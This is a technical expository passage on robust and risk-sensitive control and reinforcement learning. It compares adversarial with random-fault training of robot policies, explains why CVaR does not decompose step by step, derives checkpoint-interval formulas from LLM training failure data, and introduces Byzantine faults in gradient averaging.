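Here the intermediate controller seems a good compromise, since its average cost is 3% higher than LQG's and its worst-case cost is 24% lower. But the parameter g can't be arbitrarily small, because once g² falls to 2, the expected exponential cost is infinite for every controller. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) derives the general threshold beyond which the objective is undefined.

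The controllers in the table still rest on different assumptions. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) points out that risk-sensitive control needs a probability model of the noise and a degree of risk aversion, while H-infinity control considers only the worst case.

The connection is also useful for learning. The risk-sensitive controller is difficult to learn directly from simulated runs, so *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) trains it in the equivalent zero-sum game.

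A controller can also lose its worst-case guarantee during learning. In *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) explain that the ordinary quadratic cost rises without limit as a controller approaches instability, so a learner that reduces the cost in small steps stays stable. The risk-sensitive cost may not rise this way near the point where the worst-case guarantee fails. For the drone with g² = 4, the guarantee that the cost stays below four times the squared disturbance fails once K drops below 0.58. Just above that point, the risk-sensitive cost is only 3.4, compared with 2.3 at the best K, so one large step could take K below 0.58. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that two kinds of update, natural policy gradient and Gauss–Newton, preserve the guarantee at every step and still reach the best controller.

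### The price of robustness

A planner can also limit an opponent by asking how many things are likely to go wrong at once. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim did this in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). They consider a linear constraint, such as a weight limit, with n uncertain numbers that each lie in a known range. The plan must satisfy the constraint even if an opponent sets any Γ of them to their worst values. If the numbers are in fact independent and symmetrically distributed around the middle of their ranges, the plan violates the constraint with probability at most

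exp(−Γ²/(2n)).

Suppose a truck can carry 1,000 kg and each crate weighs 10 kg, give or take 1 kg. Loading 100 crates would overload the truck about half the time. If all the crates could weigh 11 kg at once, the limit would be 90. A criterion between these two assumes that only Γ of the n crates weigh 11 kg, and keeping the risk of overloading below 5% requires a Γ of about 2.45√n. This allows 97 crates, because 970 kg plus an extra 1 kg for each of 24 crates is within the limit. The truck then carries three crates fewer than 100, rather than ten fewer.

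The share of crates given up falls as n grows, because Γ increases only with the square root of n. A ship with a hundred times the capacity gives up about 25 crates in 10,000, whereas it would have to give up more than 900 to protect against the full worst case.

This result justifies a worst-case plan even if the planner doesn't believe an opponent exists. The imagined opponent makes the calculation easy, and the probabilities of random errors determine how much power he should have. But the argument holds only if the errors in the crates' weights are independent. If one faulty scale weighed all the crates, every crate could be 1 kg too heavy, and the truck with 97 crates would carry 1,067 kg. A dishonest supplier could cause the same overload on purpose.

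*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reviews similar bounds and notes that they are harder to obtain for more general constraints. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) uses the square-root idea to size an uncertainty set for transition probabilities. In this set, each of S components can deviate by at most τ, and the total deviation can be at most √S · τ.

### Why CVaR does not decompose step by step

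The Bellman equation works because the average over a whole run equals an average of later averages. CVaR lacks this property. Whether a payoff of 3 from now on belongs to the worst 5% of outcomes depends on what the controller has already earned, so the current state may not be enough to choose the best action.

The difficulty also appears on the opponent's side. Grand-Clément translates the opponent's limit on whole runs into a limit on transition probabilities. Along any run, the product of the factors by which the opponent has raised or lowered each step's probability must not exceed 1/α. On the machine, making sure that B faults doubles the probability of that fault, so with a limit of 20 the opponent can dictate four faults, for a factor of 16, but not five. If he dictates the first four, guarding A is still worth 3.28. He can lower this to about 2.6 by making his interventions depend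 on how the run is going. The uncertainty set is not rectangular, because the changes he makes in one state affect which changes he can make in the next.

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a way around this. They added the current risk level to the state and updated it after every step, according to how much the opponent had distorted that step. Many later papers adopted the method, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles. In 2023, Hau and colleagues showed that the method can give the wrong answer no matter how finely one divides the risk levels.

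Their counterexample has a single decision. The system starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α is 50%. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the controller can play safe and get 0, or gamble and get −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. If she plays safe, the worst half of the outcomes are all 0. If she gambles, the worst half consists of the −50s and some of the 10s, and averages −14. The best CVaR is therefore 0, but the method returns 4.

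The error comes from the order of moves. The controller should choose a policy before the opponent reweights the outcomes. Chow's method reverses this order, so the opponent sets the weight on state 1 and the controller picks her action knowing it. If he puts all the weight there, she gambles for an average of 40. If he puts 0.4 there, she plays safe and gets 6. His best choice is 0.6, where both actions give her 4, so the method may return the gamble, whose true score is −14.

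Mixed strategies don't make the order of play irrelevant here, although they would in a matrix game, because the opponent reweights complete outcomes, including the result of any coin the decision maker has tossed.

Hau and colleagues confirm that the decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) shows that for policies that do depend on it, the calculated value can be higher than the true CVaR. This happens when the step-by-step reweightings do not combine into one consistent reweighting of whole runs. Godbout and Durand also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. Their analysis covers only policies that do not randomise.

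An older approach avoids the problem by using the first formula for CVaR. For a fixed z, the controller only has to minimise her expected shortfall below z. This is an ordinary MDP once the state includes her accumulated reward, and she can then search for the best z. Hau and colleagues' result doesn't affect this method. Its drawback is that accumulated reward can be continuous and possibly unbounded, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1.

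Once a run has earned more than z, how it continues no longer affects CVaR. Suppose A faults 20% of the time and z is 1.2. A controller who has already earned 1.2 can't fall below it, so she might as well guard B, which earns more on average from then on. Rigter shows that several policies can achieve the best possible CVaR and gives an algorithm that picks the one with the highest expected value.

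CVaR can also be applied separately at each step, to the immediate reward plus the score of what follows. This restores the Bellman equation, and Grand-Clément shows that the result is an sa-rectangular robust MDP. But this criterion can be extremely cautious. With CVaR at 5% in each period, the opponent's limit of 20 applies afresh each time, so he can make B fault in every period, and guarding A is worth 0 instead of 2.6.

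The score may also depend on when the controller receives information. Suppose she gets 0 if two fair coins both land tails and 1 otherwise. If she applies CVaR at 50% once, to the final result, the score is 0.5, the average over the worst half of the outcomes. If she sees the coins one at a time and applies CVaR at 50% to each toss, the score is 0, because the worst half of the first toss is a tail and the worst half of the second is then another tail.

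Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general conditions, exponential utility and its two limits, the average and the worst case, are the only criteria that work step by step and depend only on the distribution of the total payoff. Of these, only the two limits are coherent. Exponential utility works because the relative entropy of a whole run is the sum of the expected relative entropies of its steps, so the opponent's penalty is a sum over steps, like the total reward. With discounting, the coefficient in period t is λγ^t, so the controller becomes less cautious over time, and her best policy may depend on the date as well as the state.

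## Training with random faults compared with training against an adversary

Nobody can solve a Bellman equation exactly for a simulated robot with a dozen joint angles and speeds, under either criterion. Engineers instead train a neural network by trial and error in a simulator and hope the resulting policy will cope with conditions the simulator left out, such as a slippery floor or a weak motor. To prepare the policy, they can disturb the simulator at random during training, or train a second network, the adversary, to find the most harmful disturbances.

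In theory, a minimax policy's performance guarantee still holds when faults are random. For a trained policy, it holds only if the adversary could have caused the same faults and training came close to a minimax solution. Neither is certain, and the guaranteed performance may be low anyway. The clearest test would be to train one policy with random faults and another against an adversary, then compare them under random faults and under no faults, but few studies make the whole comparison.

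### The first experiments with neural networks

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya proposed training against a disturbing opponent in 2005. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL). They used five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swimming, hopping on one leg, and running or walking on two. The adversary pushes on chosen points of the body, such as the hopper's foot, and gains whatever reward the robot loses. The robot and the adversary take turns learning, each while the other is held fixed. Unlike minimax-Q, RARL doesn't solve matrix games during training.

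The pushes are meant to stand in for errors in the simulator. For instance, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like an extra force at the robot's feet, against the direction of motion. A robot that has learned to withstand pushes might therefore also cope with friction it wasn't trained on.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and 50 without it, each from a different random start (a "seed"), then tested them with the robots' mass and the friction changed. The policies trained against the adversary generally scored higher under the changed conditions, though the paper shows this only in plots. When nothing was disturbed, the best running policy scored 5,444 with adversarial training and 5,093 without, and the best walking policy scored 5,854 with it and 5,418 without. In hopping and swimming, adversarial training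 lowered undisturbed scores by about 1% or less.

Training against an adversary improved scores even on the undisturbed task, so the policies trained without one must have fallen short of the highest average reward possible there. The adversary probably helped the robot learn, for instance by pushing it into states it would otherwise have missed. This benefit has nothing to do with the minimax criterion, and random pushes might have provided some of it. Pinto and colleagues argue that a learned adversary finds hard cases that random sampling would miss, but they compare it with training without any pushes. Their results show that pushing a robot during training helps, but not whether an adversary needs to choose the pushes.

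In 2019, Chen Tessler, Yonathan Efroni and Shie Mannor let the adversary interfere with the robot's commands instead of pushing its body. In one version, the adversary's command replaces the robot's with a fixed probability. In the other, the robot carries out a weighted average of the two commands. Replacement is Huber's contamination applied at every step, since faults occur at random but the adversary chooses what they do. This is a reasonable model of a motor controller that occasionally glitches if the planner wants protection against the worst possible glitch.

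### Several adversaries or a randomised simulator

The usual alternative to an adversary is domain randomisation. The designer lists the quantities the simulator may have wrong, such as mass and friction, gives each a range, and draws new values for every training run. The policy then learns to do well on average over these ranges.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, compared this with training against one adversary and against several. The adversary altered each of the robot's commands by up to a quarter of the maximum command. They trained each kind of policy with ten random seeds on three robots, then tested the policies on eight new combinations of high friction on some parts of the body and low friction on others. The table gives the average rewards.

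| | No disturbance in training | Randomised simulator | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against a single adversary helped the hopper a good deal, but in a separate test that varied the mass and friction of the whole robot, the hopper scored slightly lower than one trained without an adversary (1,094 against 1,182). Vinitsky and colleagues explain this with the example of a robot that walks east in a side wind. If the adversary always makes the wind blow from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. Giving the adversary a bell-curve policy, as is common in this field, doesn't solve the problem. A narrow bell curve is just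 as predictable, and a wide one produces gusts that cancel out, so the robot never learns to handle a strong, steady wind from an unknown side.

Like the saboteur of the two-part machine, the adversary needs a mixed strategy, but it has to mix over whole patterns of behaviour instead of single gusts. Vinitsky and colleagues approximate this by training a small population of adversaries and drawing one at random for each run. To check the explanation, they tested policies against adversaries from other seeds. Policies trained with a single adversary did well against their own but badly against the others, while policies trained with three were robust to all of them. The hopper's scores peaked at three adversaries and declined with more, possibly because each adversary got less training.

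Random variation did best on the ant and, narrowly, on the hopper, but by far the worst on the half-cheetah. Vinitsky and colleagues had let friction vary between 0.1 and 0.9 times its normal value, and the policy became good at very low friction at the expense of everything else. When they changed the range to between 0.5 and 1.5, random variation beat adversarial training on the half-cheetah too. Its success therefore depends on a sensible range, as expected of a method that maximises an average. They consider it an advantage of adversarial training that it needs no such range. But they chose the training settings for all the methods by their scores on changed mass and friction, so the adversarial policies also had some help from the designers' knowledge.

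*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) tests policies under random noise in the robot's commands. Its method keeps a group of adversaries that push on the robot's body, as in RARL, and trains the robot on its average result against the few most harmful ones. This resembles conditional value at risk, but averages over the worst adversaries instead of the worst runs. The researchers used ten seeds and also trained a new adversary to attack each finished policy. The scores below are on a normalised scale, where higher is better.

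| | No adversary in training | One adversary | Population, equal weights | Worst few of a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random noise | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Hopper, fresh adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah, random noise | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Half-Cheetah, fresh adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker, random noise | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
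| Walker, fresh adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Training against the worst few adversaries raised the score by 0.14 on average under random noise and by 0.37 under a new adversary, so less than half of the protection carried over to random noise. For the walker, the gain under noise was only 0.05, with standard deviations of about 0.3, so it may be due to chance.

The effect on undisturbed performance also varied. With no disturbance, the policies trained against the worst few adversaries scored higher than ordinary ones on the hopper and half-cheetah and about the same on the walker. Training against the equally weighted population cut the walker's undisturbed score from 0.85 to 0.43 and gave no protection. The table doesn't include a policy trained with random noise, which might have matched or beaten all four columns in the noise tests.

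### A learned force against a random one

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, do include training with a random force. They also try to stop the adversary from pushing too hard. In their method, the adversary maximises the ratio

(total discounted cost) / (total discounted squared force).

Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. The robot simply reduces the cost. The ratio resembles the one in H-infinity control, but Lee and Lee point out that it has no formal guarantee.

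If the ratio is taken literally, an adversary could make it arbitrarily large by pushing very gently, because a pendulum that starts slightly off balance incurs a penalty even without a disturbance. Lee and Lee's program divides by estimates of the two totals, and adds 1 to each to avoid dividing by very small numbers. This also weakens the adversary's incentive to stop pushing, so the choice of 1 may matter more than they suggest.

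The experiments tested the method on a single pendulum and a double pendulum, each balanced on a cart, with twenty seeds per training method. No adversaries were present during testing. One test applied a constant sideways force, and another changed the masses of the parts. The baselines included training with no disturbance, with randomly scaled masses, with a random force drawn from a bell curve, and with an ordinary RARL adversary.

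The double pendulum is hard to balance, and a fall ends the run with a penalty. On this task, the ratio method had the lowest cost at every force. With no force, its cost was 0.08, compared with 0.91 for random-force training and about 2.4 for training without disturbances. At a force of 4, its policies fell in 8% of runs, while those from each of the main baselines fell in more than half. At a force of 6, which was more than the adversary had been allowed in training, the ratio method's advantage nearly disappeared, and its policies fell in 78% of runs.

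Random-force training did better than the other baselines, including the ordinary adversary, at forces up to 2 and in eight of the nine combinations of masses. Its average cost over those combinations was 1.28, against 0.89 for the ratio method, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So this experiment doesn't show that training against a learned adversary works better than training with random forces when the masses change, which is a disturbance that no opponent chooses and that neither method included in training.

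On the single pendulum, the results were different again. Lower costs are better in this table.

| Disturbance in training | No disturbance in testing | Constant force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Ordinary adversary | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Adversary with the cost ratio | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

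Training against an ordinary adversary hardly changed the results under force, while training on random masses improved results with changed masses and worsened them under force. The ratio method tripled the cost on the undisturbed task. Tessler's two kinds of action-robust training, with the adversary's share set at 10%, raised it much further, to 4.24 for replacement and 8.17 for averaging. Training against an adversary can therefore make a policy perform worse on a task it would have learned well without one. Lee and Lee conclude that their method helps mainly where an unregulated adversary would be most destabilising.

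The random force may also have had little effect because successive pushes largely cancelled out. This would happen if the program drew a new force at every step, as the description suggests. The average of a hundred independent pushes with a standard deviation of 3 has a standard deviation of only 0.3. A random force that stayed constant throughout each run would have been closer to the test force, which never changed direction. It would also have been a fairer test of whether the learned adversary was needed.

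### Paying for each fault

The disturbances discussed so far act constantly or at random. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies faults that take over one member of a team. Its method, MARTA, splits the adversary into two parts. A "switcher" observes the state and each agent's intended action, then decides whether one agent should malfunction and which one. The faulty agent then acts either at random or in the way that harms the team most. The switcher tries to minimise the team's reward, as the stopper did in Mguni's 2019 game, but it can cause faults repeatedly and incurs a penalty c for each one.

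Suppose a fair coin normally decides which part of the two-part machine faults, but an opponent who sees which part the controller guards can choose the fault himself for a charge of 1 point. If she guards A, breaking B would lower her score by only half a point on average, so he lets the coin decide. If she guards B, letting the coin decide would leave her with 2.75 points when the running machine is worth 5, so he accepts the charge, breaks A and ends the game. She therefore learns that leaving A unguarded is dangerous without having to practise against endless faults in B. At any charge below 0.5, he would break B every time she guarded A, and she would earn nothing.

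In a task where agents drive through a road junction, the switcher concentrated faults at crossings, entrances and exits. Raising the penalty on faults made them rarer. A second version replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of faults and adds the number remaining to the state, as in the lightning model.

Mguni and colleagues attached MARTA to two standard algorithms for training teams, QMIX and VDN. They tested the teams with random faults, which in most tests had a probability between 10% and 60% per step. The table gives average final scores over three seeds, without and with MARTA.

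| | QMIX | VDN |
|---|---|---|
| Road junction | −54.2 to −48.2 | −40.1 to −24.9 |
| Collecting food together | 0.65 to 0.94 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Chasing an evader | 395 to 480 | 347 to 420 |
| StarCraft, three units a side | 1.14 to 2.45 | 2.57 to 5.57 |
| StarCraft, eight units a side | 4.18 to 4.57 | 5.08 to 5.58 |
| StarCraft, mixed units | 4.87 to 6.08 | 6.05 to 7.31 |

All twelve scores improved, which is unlikely to be luck. The individual gains are much less certain. The headline gain of 116.7%, from 2.57 to 5.57, comes from three seeds per method with standard deviations of 3.14 and 1.74, so the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Mguni and colleagues say they report each method's best checkpoint, which tends to overstate the results of methods whose scores fluctuate, although the table averages the last five. With QMIX at the road junction, MARTA also slowed learning,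 and the score accumulated over training was 42% worse.

These gains alone can't show that aimed faults are better than random ones, because it isn't clear from the description whether the teams without MARTA also trained with faults. In a separate, more useful comparison, Mguni and colleagues replaced the switcher with a coin flip that triggered faults at random, and they report much better results with the learned switcher. They show this only in a plot and do not say whether the coin and the switcher caused equally many faults. If the numbers differed, some of the difference in results may come from how often faults occurred rather than when.

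MARTA was also compared with EIR, which prepares agents for teammates who may turn against them. The two did about equally well when the same agent was always the faulty one. MARTA did better in all four tasks when the fault could move from agent to agent during testing, which the training had not prepared them for. This is fairly direct evidence that selective training can help with random faults whose distribution differs from the one in training. The main results all come from tests with faults, so they don't measure how much performance a team gives up when there are none.

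### When the adversary is too strong

Every method here has to limit the adversary. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an adversary with unlimited strength can prevent the robot from doing its task. Dong and colleagues give the example of a helicopter controller whose adversary may set physically impossible weather conditions. The controller then performs worse in real weather because it has learned to handle conditions that cannot occur.

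Over-caution and instability are separate problems, although both look like a bad policy at the end of training. A minimax policy should be over-cautious if the permitted disturbances are too harsh, and better learning would only make it more cautious. Instability is a failure to learn, since a robot that falls over in the first second of every run learns little about walking, whatever its goal.

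Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a narrow bridge to illustrate the difficulty of training against an adversary. A robot can recover from a strong disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance makes crossing the bridge impossible. If another route is nearly the same length, the robot should learn to avoid the bridge. Otherwise, the adversary has to use weaker disturbances there, or the robot will never learn to cross.

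Their adversary therefore adjusts its strength to the situation. Let Q be the most the robot can earn from here without attacks, and Q_worst the most it can earn under the strongest ones. The attack must leave the robot able to earn at least

Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst),

where α is between 0 and 1. If the two values are 10 and 2 and α is 0.6, for example, at least 6.8 must remain within reach. On a small grid with penalties along the way, an ordinary robust planner stayed away from the goal altogether, while a planner facing this weaker adversary with α = 0.3 reached it.

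For a neural network, nobody knows these values exactly, so the method trains another network to estimate them. Schott and colleagues tried it on the half-cheetah, starting from a policy that could already run. The adversary distorted the sensor readings in the direction that was most harmful according to the policy's value estimates. They ran three seeds for 30 million steps and compared the results with training at a constant attack strength and at a strength drawn at random for each attack.

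Policies trained at a constant attack strength coped well with attacks of that strength, but poorly with much weaker or much stronger ones. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, and training against the adaptive adversary did better still, with the best results at α = 0.6. The undisturbed score also held up better. All the tests used attacks in a harmful direction, so they don't show how these policies would handle random sensor noise. But the constant-strength results suggest that a policy trained on severe faults may not manage mild ones.

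Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, go further and make the adversary back off when the robot is already in trouble. Their method, RACER, assigns each state a risk R(s), which grows as, say, the torso sinks below a safe height. The adversary's reward is

−(r + R(s)),

where r is the robot's reward. It still gains by making the robot earn less, but it pays for keeping the robot in a risky state. If the safe height is 1 metre and each missing metre counts 2, a robot with its torso at 0.7 metres costs the adversary 0.6 per step. A further term in training discourages RACER's two estimates of each action's value from drifting apart, which Wu and colleagues say adversarial disturbances otherwise cause.

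With an unrestricted adversary, a simulated walker spent much of its training low, tilted and nearly motionless. With the risk term, it spent more of its training upright and moving. Over five seeds, rewards were higher and steadier when the adversary eased off in risky states than when it ignored the risk, and results were worst when it attacked harder in those states. These results are learning curves, not tests on new faults. If the adversary was present during the measurements, its weaker attacks would account for part of the improvement.

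Agents seem to learn most from disturbances when the outcome still depends on their response. This may explain why RACER withholds disturbances in dangerous states while MARTA seeks such states out. An agent at a busy crossing can still avoid a collision by reacting well, whereas a robot that has nearly hit the ground usually can't do much. Random faults can occur in either situation. A motor may fail just as the robot stumbles, and a policy trained with RACER will have had less practice at handling that.

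### Training cases and training goals

An adversary can help find useful training cases without defining the policy's objective. Dong and colleagues prove a result about random search that shows when an adversary is worth using. The arithmetic is the same as for tests without failures. If 5% of disturbances are nearly as harmful as the worst one, about 60 random draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% are that harmful, it takes about 3,000 draws. Random training is therefore adequate when harmful faults are common, and an adversary becomes more valuable as they get rarer.

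But an adversary that picks the training cases also changes how often they occur. Suppose part A of the two-part machine faults in 5% of periods in actual use, so that always guarding B is worth 6.55 and always guarding A only 0.50. During training, an adversary breaks A in 80% of the periods in which it is unguarded, and otherwise leaves the faults to chance. Always guarding B then appears to be worth only 0.24, so the controller learns to guard A, which in actual use earns less than a tenth of what guarding B would.

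The adversary did find the fault that matters, and the reweighting used for rare breakdowns would correct its frequency. Each fault in A while it is unguarded would count as one sixteenth of a fault (0.05/0.8), and each period in which A is unguarded and survives would count as 4.75 periods (0.95/0.2). Guarding B would again be worth 6.55.

None of the adversarial methods above makes this correction. They train policies for harsher conditions than random faults produce, but their evaluations rely largely on average scores. Under random faults, such a policy may do well because the harder training cases helped despite the harsher goal, or do badly because of that goal even though the cases were useful. Training against the same adversary with and without the correction could separate the two effects.

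The correction requires the true fault probabilities, which a designer often doesn't have. The designer can instead limit the adversary's strength, impose a penalty for each fault, or require that a share of the reward be preserved. A penalty is no easier to set than a probability, because it also determines how much of the ordinary payoff the policy will give up to protect itself against a given fault.

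## Faults in the learning process itself

Faults can affect the training process itself, as well as the simulator, where an adversary chooses which faults a policy practises on. A computer may crash and lose hours of unsaved work, a machine may return a wrong result, or someone may falsify the rewards the program learns from. In each case, the planner can again assume either that faults occur at random or that an opponent chooses them.

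### How often to save

Training a large language model takes weeks on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs usually have to work in step, so one broken GPU stops them all. Operators therefore periodically save the state of the training as a checkpoint, and after a failure they restart from the latest one. Saving more often reduces the work lost in each failure but takes time away from training.

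Let T be the hours of training between saves, c the time each save takes, and M the average time between failures. Saving costs a share c/T of the training time. A random failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys half an interval's work on average, as *GoCkpt* (2025) notes. The total share lost is therefore about

c/T + T/(2M).

The total time lost is smallest when saving and failures each take the same share, which gives a save interval of T = √(2cM), where c is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. John Young published this formula in 1974, and John Daly refined it in 2006. If a save takes 0.05 hours (three minutes) and failures come every 10 hours on average, the operator should save every hour. She then loses 5% of the time to saving and 5% to failures.

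An opponent who knows the schedule can cause the same number of failures but time each one just before a save. Each failure then destroys a whole interval's work, so the loss is c/T + T/M. The best interval is √(cM), or 0.71 hours, and the loss is 14.1%. In *Checkpointing Imprecise Computation*, Bettati, Bowen and Chung (1992) derived this rule for tasks with deadlines. For a task that takes τ hours and may fail up to k times, their best interval is √(τc/k), which is the same formula with M = τ/k. They capped the number of failures because guaranteeing a deadline requires knowing how much time to reserve for repeated work.

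| Time between saves | Loss with random timing | Loss with worst timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.71 hours | 10.6% | 14.1% |

An operator who plans for random failures but faces an opponent, or the reverse, loses less than one percentage point. The opponent does more damage than chance, but the operator can do little to reduce it by changing the interval. A good estimate of how many failures to expect is much more useful to her than knowing whether someone is timing them.

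She can also keep the schedule secret. If she starts it at a random point within the hour, and picks a new one after every restart, a failure at a time the opponent chose in advance destroys at most half an hour's work on average. This brings her loss back to about 10%.

An opponent with no limit on failures strikes before every save, so the run never progresses. Every interval between saves is then equally bad, and the operator can't use this model to choose one. A deviation budget solves the problem by limiting the number of failures. *Cooperative Checkpointing for Supercomputing Systems* (Oliner, 2005) leaves the number unlimited and instead compares each saving rule with a planner who knows in advance when every failure will occur.

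In Oliner's model, a program requests a save at regular intervals of length I, and a rule grants or refuses each request. The rule's competitive ratio is the largest factor by which the planner with foresight can save more work than the rule does. No deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 + ⌊c/I⌋, where c is the time a save takes and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Granting every request achieves this ratio. With hourly requests and three-minute saves, the ratio is 2. The worst case is a failure after almost 2.1 hours, just before the second save finishes. By then the rule has saved one hour of work, while the planner with foresight would have skipped the first save and saved two hours.

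This criterion can lead to poor choices when failures are random. Suppose the program requests a save after every three minutes of work, and each save takes three minutes. Granting every request has the best possible ratio, 3, but half the time goes to saving. Granting the first request and then every twentieth has a ratio of 22, but loses only about 10% of its time when random failures occur every 10 hours on average.

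A model of random failures can also lead to poor decisions. Oliner proves that a regular schedule based on a constant failure rate can do arbitrarily worse than one that fits the true distribution of failure times.

### How often training runs fail

In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, and automated recovery kept the run training effectively more than 90% of the time.

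More recent figures come from three sources. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 6,144 GPUs that restarted 103 times in 20.2 days. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a smaller run on a Korean cluster in late 2025. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's newer figures for two job sizes. The next table compares the rates. Meta reports interruptions per server (2.3 per 1,000 servers a day), so the 32,000-GPU row assumes eight GPUs per server.

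| | GPUs in use | Hours between failures | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 | 51,000 |
| Lablup | 480 | 56.2 | 27,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, smaller job | 32,000 | 2.6 | 83,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, larger job | 100,000 | 0.3 | 30,000 |
| Reflection AI | 6,144 | 4.7 | 29,000 |

The last column is only a rough comparison, because the sources don't all count the same events and the hardware differs. It still shows that the operator can't simply copy a failure rate from someone else's cluster.

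In Lablup's data, saves took an estimated 18 seconds during the main phase of training, for which the formula gives an interval of 45 minutes. The actual interval was 2.2 hours, about three times as long, but the expected loss was only 2.2%, compared with 1.3% at the optimal interval. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model whose developers followed it more closely, saving every 48 minutes.

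In 23 runs that ended abnormally, Lablup measured an average loss of 0.98 hours of work, slightly less than half the usual interval between saves, as one would expect if the failures were randomly timed. But the losses were not evenly spread. Some unexpected failures destroyed two or three hours of work, while some operators deliberately stopped a run just after a save and lost only a few minutes. A worst-case opponent would instead stop the run just before a save.

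In a second check, Reflection AI's run showed no sign that crashes clustered after restarts. The run typically took 50 minutes after a restart to regain 95% of full speed, and 19 times it crashed again before it had finished speeding up. Random failures at a constant rate of one per 4.7 hours would produce about 17 such crashes. However, several power failures took down Reflection AI's whole fleet, and a failure rate for single machines would not account for this common cause.

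Restarts take time even when little work is lost. Reflection AI lost about an hour to a typical restart, including the slow start. Because this loss doesn't depend on the interval between saves, the formula leaves it out. Over the whole run, 77.0% of the time went into training steps the company kept. That share was 92.3% in the last fifth of the run, after engineers had adjusted alarms, changed how often they saved and improved the detection of bad hardware. These shares don't count the slow start as lost time.

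Larger clusters lose more training time to failures. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues found that restarts also take longer. On 100,000 GPUs they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart, which leaves 44% of the time for training. They describe the 18 minutes as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. Scaling their failure rate on 32,000 GPUs up to 100,000 would give about 50 minutes between failures, so either reliability was worse at the larger scale or the two figures count different things.

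No choice of interval can make up for a ten-minute restart every 18 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues instead divide the GPUs into replicas, each of which trains a copy of the model on part of the data. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts and the others keep training. This cuts the pause to three minutes and raises effective training time to 80% of the total.

Random failures also leave evidence about which machines are bad. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large jobs. Most exclusions happened because operators suspected a server of being slow or faulty. Removing a bad server helps when the fault stays in that server, but it would do nothing against an opponent who could move his attacks to another one.

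### Crashes, silent errors and Byzantine faults

Faults that let a training run continue with wrong numbers are more troublesome than failures that stop it, because they are harder to notice. In large-scale training, each worker (a GPU or group of GPUs) computes a gradient from its own batch of data. The gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to reduce its error. The system averages the workers' gradients and uses the result to update the parameters.

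A worker can fail in three ways. In a crash, it stops and sends nothing. In silent data corruption, defective hardware produces a wrong result without an error message. In a Byzantine fault, the worker may send any message, including the most harmful one. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

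Suppose four healthy workers report 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for one entry of the gradient. The table shows how the fifth worker's report affects the mean and the median (the middle value when the reports are sorted).

| Fifth worker's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the system leaves it out | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000.8 | 1.0 |
| −4 | 0 | 1.0 |

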